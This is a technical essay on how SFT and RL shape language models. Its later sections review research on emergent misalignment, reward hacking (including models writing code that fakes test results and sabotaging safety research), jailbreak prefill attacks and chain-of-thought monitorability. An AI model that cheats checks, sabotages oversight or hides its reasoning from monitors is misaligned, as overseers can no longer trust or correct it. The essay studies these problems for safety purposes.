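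These results fit the explanation but don't test it, because the models differed in both the loss and the source of the answers they were trained on. Every distilled model learned through SFT from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and every RL-trained model learned through a policy gradient from its own. Zhou and Li likewise report that an SFT model kept more than twice as much of the solution space as one trained with RL.

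### Covering every peak or settling on one

The loss could also explain the difference, because SFT and RL minimise the KL divergence in opposite orders. In forward KL, the average runs over the target distribution, which for SFT is the training data. The SFT loss equals this divergence plus a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\pi_{\text{data}})$$

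The entropy of the data, $H$, doesn't depend on the model. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is an average over the model's own answers. Here $\pi^*$ is the reweighted reference model derived earlier.

Suppose there are two good ways to solve a problem, A and B. The target distribution gives each a probability of 0.495 and gives the remaining 0.01 to a muddled mixture of the two. The table compares two imperfect models.

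| Model | A | Muddle | B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Mostly A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the model that spreads its probability, even though a third of its answers are muddled, while reverse KL is lower for the model that nearly always uses A. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls the first tendency "mode-covering" and the second "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

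Reverse KL doesn't force a model to drop B, because a model that can represent both peaks can match the target exactly, which makes the divergence zero in either order. But reverse KL penalizes dropping B much less than forward KL does. If the target has only the two peaks, with equal probability, a model that always uses A has a reverse KL of 0.69 and an infinite forward KL. Sampling makes recovery harder, because once a model has stopped writing B, it can't learn from its own answers that B also works.

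In experiments, RL preserves a model's old abilities better than SFT does, although the picture above seems to predict the opposite because SFT covers every peak. Lambert explains that the prediction assumes a model with a single peak, while a language model has many. SFT covers the peaks in its training data, and if the data contain only mathematics, nothing in the loss protects the model's other abilities. He also points out that RL is exactly a reverse-KL problem only when it includes a KL penalty, and many RLVR runs don't include one.

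### Forgetting and the distance a model moves

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared it under SFT and RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They measured the language model's forgetting with six unrelated tests.

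The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare SFT and RL at the same score on the new task. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tests barely changed with RL but fell with SFT. The drop was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the old tests.

Two differences between RL and SFT could explain this. In RL, the model learns from its own answers, and training makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by training on the chemistry questions with four methods.

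| | Model's own answers | Answers from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | SFT on its own correct answers | Ordinary SFT |
| Right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

SimPO trains on pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and here the wrong ones came from another model. SFT on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved much like ordinary SFT. The results therefore depended on where the answers came from, and little on whether training used wrong ones. This is the most direct test of the explanation, although it measures forgetting and not coverage. An equivalent test for coverage would compare the same four methods on pass@k at large $k$.

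The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, averaged over prompts from the new task. In the language models, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The divergence is useful because developers can measure it without data from the old tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used a small image network so that they could train many models to completion. Its old task was to recognise clothes, and its new task was to name a digit, with any digit of the right parity (even or odd) counted as correct. The divergence explained 96% of the variation across SFT and RL together, while the size of the change in the network's weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it.

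The digit task also shows why a model that learns from its own answers stays close to where it started. Suppose the network is given a 4 and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.4 to "9". Both "4" and "8" are correct. Removing "9" and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17, a distribution with a divergence of 0.51 from the original. Always answering "8" is just as accurate, but its divergence is 2.30. SFT with "8" as the label trains the network to always answer "8", while RL rewards both correct answers and so doesn't push the network toward "8" alone.

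In general, let $q$ be any distribution with all its probability on correct answers, $p$ the starting model's success rate, and $\pi_0^+$ the starting model's own mix of correct answers. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0^+) - \log p$$

The last term is fixed, so the closest perfectly accurate distribution is $\pi_0^+$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy gradient converges to the closest perfect policy the model can represent. Real RL runs often don't get that close, as their lost coverage shows. (The theorem also uses the divergence in the reverse order, which explained slightly less of the forgetting in the digit experiment, 93%.)

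Two more experiments show that SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. In the digit task, the researchers worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. In the second experiment, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused about as much forgetting as RL.

The effect of training on a set of answers therefore depends on how likely the starting model was to produce them, and who wrote them is only a rough guide to that. Training on another model's answer does little harm if the starting model could easily have written it, but it probably also adds little to what the model can do. Distillation extends a model's coverage through unfamiliar answers, which also move the model furthest from where it started.

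Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can still make it worse if the answers stay fixed while the model changes. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The expected update is zero at the start, but each batch differs slightly from the average, so the model drifts and the fixed answers gradually become off-policy. RL avoids this by sampling new answers throughout training.

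### When the rules of a task change

A model can also do well on the task it trained on and fail on a slightly different one. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied this with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". Other tests changed the images, using red cards instead of black ones or cities other than New York.

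The researchers first trained the model with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The table gives percentage scores under the changed conditions.

| Test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
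| Navigation from images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score, while more SFT lowered them all. The largest drop was from 80.8% to 1.3%. Lambert takes this as evidence that SFT destroyed spatial reasoning the model already had, but a score that low could also mean that the model kept answering in compass directions. In that case, SFT had tied the model to those terms and might have left much of its spatial reasoning intact.

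The RL runs also had an advantage largely unrelated to the loss, because after each attempt the model received feedback on its errors from a checker and could try again. RL raised the score on the new card values by 5.99 points with ten checks, but by only 0.48 points with one. Much of the improvement on this test therefore depended on practice in revising answers.

RL also needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the Llama model, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling replies that the software couldn't extract an answer from. But RL failed to restore performance on the changed rules when the model had already been through too much SFT.

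In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the amount of SFT by testing models on the new card values throughout training, using the text version of the card game. Scores on these values rose early in SFT and then fell, even as the models kept improving on the original rules.

| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
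| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52 | 8.97 | 15.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.67 | 17.09 | 19.66 |

RL restored most of the accuracy under the changed rules that the models had lost during later SFT, but neither model exceeded its best SFT score. Stopping SFT at that best point would have made RL unnecessary for reaching these scores, though the models would have been less accurate under the original rules. The comparison slightly favours early stopping, because Jin and colleagues used the changed-rule scores to choose the best point. The Qwen result is also weak, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 234 problems, which would make its fall and recovery about six problems each.

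Jin and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' weights. Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions, each with a strength. Both SFT and RL left the strengths almost unchanged and rotated the directions in nearly identical patterns. Resetting the directions in the first quarter of the layers recovered 70% to 80% of the performance on the changed rules. So SFT and RL can have opposite effects on a model's scores even when their changes to its weights look similar.

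Shenfeld and colleagues similarly warn about reports that RL changes only a small share of a model's weights. In their runs, the apparent sparsity came from storing the weights at low precision, which rounded many small updates to zero. At higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

Better data may also narrow the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the difference in vision-language models to the training examples and proposes filtering them. It also notes that SFT on a stronger model's answers can outperform RL on reasoning in relatively small models. "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" is therefore too broad. Chu and colleagues showed what happens after long SFT on one narrow task with one fixed set of rules.

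### Why checking can be easier than producing

The source of the answers doesn't fully explain why RL often beats training directly on the available data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examined this for human preferences, where the data record which of two answers people liked better. A developer can train the language model directly on these comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), or first train a reward model on them and then have the language model write new answers and learn from the reward model's scores.

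Swamy and colleagues prove that training with a reward model produces the same final model as training directly on the preference data, if the reward model and the language model can represent the same functions and optimisation is perfect. Sampling new answers can't create new information about what people like. They also show that a method that treats each reference answer as good and the model's own sample as bad has the same expected update as supervised fine-tuning, so a model's own answers are useful only if something scores them.

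In practice, the route through a reward model worked better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text and used DPO for both routes, so only the training answers differed. For the reward-model route, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and they trained it on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. This route's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, whether they used the full dataset or a fraction of it. Neither longer training nor nearly three times as many prompts explained the gap.

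Their explanation is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one, so a model can learn to check from fewer examples. Checking a path through a maze only requires testing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction. Once training has found a simple checker, RL only has to search among the policies that this checker scores highly.

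If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this first by cutting the summaries to two words, which makes writing one about as easy as judging one. The advantage shrank to about one point. Then they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a human-written reference, and the advantage disappeared. To check a summary on that measure, a model would need to know the reference, and then it could write the reference out.

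The argument also implies that direct training should catch up given enough data. RLVR differs because its checker is a program that needs no training. The checker can also show whether a new answer is right, which is information the training data lack.

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, used ordinary SFT data to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a separate model scores how close each one is in meaning to the reference answer. That score is the reward. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way had a win rate of 26.34%, compared with 21.01% after SFT on the same data. SFT followed by RLSR raised it to 30.73%.

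Other tests show a trade-off. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B, using the smaller of the two models that measured similarity.

| Test | Base model | SFT | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 32.95 | 23.11 | 32.72 |
| MATH | 14.00 | 10.12 | 13.82 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.20 | 44.51 | 40.24 |

With the same reference answers, RLSR stayed closer to the base model than SFT did on all three tests. It avoided the losses from SFT but gained less in programming. The source explanation predicts this, but the learning rate for SFT was 30 times as high, which could account for part of the difference.

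### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher grades each token of the student's own answer, gives the student much more detailed outside help than a right-or-wrong mark. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.59. The average advantage over the student's tokens is minus the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, so training moves the student towards the teacher. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) derives the same update, apart from a constant, as a policy gradient. Thinking Machines could implement the method in code that already has a KL penalty by replacing the reference model with the teacher.

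An experiment by Thinking Machines shows how much it helps to score every token instead of the whole answer. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher on AIME 2024 in under ten steps, and they estimate that this took 50 to 100 times less computation than the RL. Both models learned from answers they wrote themselves, so the main difference was the scoring. Thinking Machines suggest that RL uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, which is much quicker to copy once it is known.

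On-policy distillation is also limited by sampling, since the teacher can score only what the student generates. Thinking Machines therefore used SFT first to make new kinds of text likely enough for the student to sample. But the limit is looser than in RLVR, because the teacher can score a correct first step highly even if the rest of the answer is wrong, so the student can learn without getting a whole solution right.

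However, the teacher's scores can be misleading after the student makes a mistake. In one example from Thinking Machines, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as only an arithmetic problem and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that led to the error, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from those phrases. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* argues that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as the student's answer gets longer. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers need to check how reliable the teacher's scores are on text the student wrote.

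SFT can also be used to add knowledge, and on-policy distillation can then repair the damage SFT caused. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew their internal documents, so they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. They then ran on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, using general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
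|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| After SFT on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

The original model contained little information about the documents and so couldn't have taught their contents, but it could be used to restore most of the behaviour that SFT had weakened. The fine-tuned model kept what it had learned from the documents, and its score on questions about them rose by five points.

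## What the two claims imply for a model's dispositions and for safety testing

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns mathematics and code, where a program can check whether a model succeeded. Safety researchers also care about dispositions, meaning what a model tends to do when it could do several things. For example, a model that fails a task might report the failure or hide it, and a model given a problem might solve it or cheat the checker. There is seldom doubt that a model can do these things, since any model that can write fiction can write dialogue for a liar. The important questions are how often it does them in ordinary use and how training changes that rate.

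### Selecting a character or building a new one

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, makes a claim about character that resembles the first claim, which is about abilities. To predict text well, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds write and act. Post-training then selects and refines one character, "the Assistant", which users talk to. On this view, each training example works as evidence about the Assistant, so training a model to give a certain answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer, including in its other traits.

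Some odd behaviour fits this account. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about hiding a secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips". That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it's hard to see how post-training would have rewarded it.

Supporters of this view can also point to how much each stage of training narrows a model's output. Suppose a task needs one particular answer of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000. Random text would match it with probability $10^{-500}$. If pretraining raises that to 1 in 1,000 and RL raises it to 9 in 10, pretraining has multiplied the chance by $10^{497}$ and RL by 900. But most of pretraining's gain comes from learning things like grammar and facts, which an honest model and a dishonest one both need, so the factor of 900 may be the part that matters for dispositions.

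The opposing view is that enough reward pressure produces behaviour that no human text contains. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a 2026 post, illustrates this with a model trained on the writing of three people: rude Larry, polite Bob, and clever, honest Alice. SFT on helpful answers makes the model write more like Bob and Alice, though it could still write like Larry. RL reinforces whatever earns reward, whether or not any of the three would do it. The post accepts that weak RL may still be a way of choosing among characters, but argues that strong RL isn't. Its main evidence is that models' written reasoning can become harder to read under RL. It doesn't define the boundary between weak and strong RL.

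Marks and colleagues don't rule this out. They note that networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through RL alone, so RL can create goal-directed behaviour without any human characters to select from. They expect their account may explain less as developers scale up post-training, although they hadn't noticed this happening during 2025.

One of their experiments shows a disposition that was missing from the base model. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, ending the text just before the result. In one version, Sonnet 4.5 continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. So post-training affected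 what the model wrote in the user's voice as well as the Assistant's, and sampling the base model wouldn't have revealed the preference.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When the training data presented the insecure code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The selection view can explain this, because insecure code suggests a malicious author when it is slipped into someone's program but not when it is requested for a course.

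Would sampling the starting model have given any warning? Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same eight questions and found no misaligned answers in 400 samples. (The true rate could still have been as high as 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level.)

But the model's internal activity already differed depending on whether a speaker was described as reckless or careful. Nadaf had the model read the same answers after each description, and in four unrelated subject areas the differences in activity lay largely along the same few directions. Nadaf then removed those directions from the model's activity throughout a fine-tuning run that otherwise produced 27.7% misaligned answers, and the rate fell to zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model, without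 fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

These results come from one model that had already been through post-training, so they don't show that the directions came from pretraining. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention did more than block that behaviour's spread. The security-course version of the data didn't prevent misalignment in this model, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on it, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the ordinary insecure code.

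*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about pretraining. It identifies internal features that control emergent misalignment in four open models, then searches a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to those features. The search repeatedly turned up stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

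Emergent misalignment also appears under RL. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced it with SFT, using wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. RL supplies only a score, so the model couldn't have copied its malicious answers from someone else's text. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may be activating something the model already represents.

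They also trained "helpful-only" versions of both models, which hadn't been through the usual safety training. The helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% on their misalignment test before any of this fine-tuning, though only in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After SFT on wrong advice, it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. But after RL, the helpful-only o3-mini was much more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Wang and colleagues guess that the starting model's behaviour matters more when a model learns from its own answers. We would expect this from the sampling argument, because RL can reinforce only what the model writes, while SFT supplies the text it learns from.

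They looked for a mechanism by comparing 2.1 million internal features of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most influential, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Marks and colleagues note that it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without further training.

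Harmful fine-tuning may do more than select a malicious character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether it also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve the base model's answers in many different roles. If the Assistant still became malicious, selection could happen without this damage.

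These experiments show that a disposition can be "already in the model" in two senses. The model can have the internal machinery to write as a malicious character, or it can sometimes write as one in response to ordinary questions. The selection view requires only that the machinery exist, but a tester who samples the starting model can detect the disposition only if it sometimes appears in the answers.

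### How a rare habit becomes common

Even on the selection view, RL can strengthen bad habits the base model learned in pretraining by rewarding them. Pretraining text contains plenty of fraud, manipulation and power-seeking, along with many fictional AIs that turn on people. Marks and colleagues report that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

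Reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, is a good example. A model might write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. Suppose a model cheats like this once in 10,000 attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 10% of the time. If a developer keeps the passing answers and fine-tunes the model on them, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by ten. After four rounds, the model cheats about half the time, assuming its honest attempts get no better. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, this would take about 87 rounds. Cheating therefore spreads fastest on tasks that the model can't yet do well, which are also where developers have most to gain from RL.

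*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, shows that the effects can spread further. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, through synthetic documents or the prompt, and then ran RL on real coding tasks that the model could cheat on. At about the time it learned to cheat, its previously low scores on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour rose sharply. The model cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research, although training had rewarded neither. Because the researchers had supplied the hacks, the study doesn't show whether RL would have found them unaided. But they hadn't taught the wider misbehaviour, and sampling the starting model would have given little warning of it.

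Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat. This method, called inoculation prompting, works much like the security-course version of the insecure code. The reward was the same with and without the instruction, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence for the selection view, because the instruction changed what cheating implied about the character doing it.

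Wang and colleagues got a milder result from reward hacking on real coding tasks. Their model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The difference may be partly due to their test for broad misalignment, which consisted of 44 chat questions. In the Anthropic study, safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A model could therefore pass a set of chat questions and still be unsafe with access to a codebase.

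### Sampling the starting model as an early warning

If RL mostly makes existing behaviour more reliable, a developer can learn a lot before training begins by giving the starting model the tasks planned for RL, sampling many answers to each, and reading the highest-scoring ones. If a few of those earned their reward by cheating, training will probably make cheating more common.

The number of samples matters because an RL run itself draws a very large number of them. The longest run by Yue and colleagues, which was small by industry standards, would have drawn about 460,000 answers (450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem). The table compares a run of that size with a test of 10,000 answers.

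| How often the model cheats | Chance that the test finds a case | Chance that a case occurs in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 37% |

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the test would probably miss a habit that RL would almost certainly get a chance to reinforce. The table's figures also depend on someone recognising cheating when they see it, and on the model cheating equally often on every task. But a habit may appear on only a few tasks, and a test that leaves those out could miss it however many answers it samples.

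Early warning also fails when RL adds abilities. As with long solutions in mathematics, practice on other tasks can make each step of a complicated cheat more reliable, until the model can complete a cheat that it almost never could have before. A developer can partly address this by repeating the test on saved versions of the model throughout training, since a cheat that was out of reach at the start may show up in the test before it becomes common.

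For SFT on outside answers, the training data is the place to look for new behaviour, because that behaviour may not occur in the starting model. RL has no such dataset to inspect in advance, since the model generates its training data as it trains. But reading the SFT data isn't enough. Insecure code can teach a model malice without looking as if it would, and Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is easier to spot.

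The experiments on Countdown suggest another kind of safety test. After RL, a model had stopped starting certain solutions but could still finish them when Zhou and Li supplied the opening. Safety training may similarly stop a model from starting harmful answers but leave it able to finish them. Marks and colleagues discuss attacks that add a strange string of text to a harmful request to make the model begin its answer with something like "Sure, here's". The model then tends to continue the answer. Testers who only ask questions and count refusals will miss this, so they should also supply the first words of a harmful answer and see whether the model continues. If it does, the model can still produce the behaviour, but this doesn't show that further training will make it common.

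Testers can also examine a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before their sampling test did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity while it read the test questions, measured before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. The pretrained model's alignment scores predicted this only weakly. For misalignment that training doesn't directly reward, the starting model's internal activity may therefore be a better guide than its answers.

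### Reasoning that leaves no written trace

Much safety testing relies on reading a model's chain of thought. If RL makes that reasoning unreadable, testers lose one of their best tools. Such a change would also support the construction view.

The evidence that RL makes a model's reasoning less informative to a monitor is mixed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that RL at the largest scale then in use hadn't meaningfully reduced how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning. Google found a clear loss in a small experimental run in which the reasoning affected the reward. The share of reward hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned its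 hacks about as often as before. So the loss seems to have come from grading the reasoning, not from RL itself.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough, though. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a badly specified reward can also make the reasoning less informative. It adds that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so pressure on one can affect the other.

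Readable reasoning is only weak evidence that RL has not changed a model's dispositions. A model can write clear English and still leave out the step that decided its answer. How much it can leave out depends on how well it can solve problems without writing out the steps, which seems to depend heavily on pretraining.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how well models reason without written steps at several stages of training. Models did this better when their base models had lower perplexity, meaning the base models predicted text better. Some changes to the models' architecture also helped. RL and training on model-generated data could instead increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains, which might help it keep signs of misbehaviour out. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect measures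 of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

The finding that RL can raise models' control over their reasoning differs from OpenAI's March 2026 report that this control fell quickly with more post-training. The later study doesn't claim that RL always raises it, so the direction of the effect may depend on the model and the training recipe. Developers would need to measure the effect for each new model.

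The finding about pretraining weakens the main argument for the construction view, because written reasoning can become less informative without any RL. A developer who used very little RL could therefore still end up with a model that does much of its reasoning without writing it down. Sampling would then be less useful as a warning, because a tester may be unable to tell whether a wrong answer is a mistake or a deliberate failure.

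Unlike a rare habit, the ability to work without written reasoning is easy to track. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (December 2026) gathers evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly predicts how well its fine-tuned versions perform without written reasoning. The post calls on every frontier lab to publish that relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. A developer could then estimate, before post-training starts, how much a model will be able to do without writing out its reasoning.
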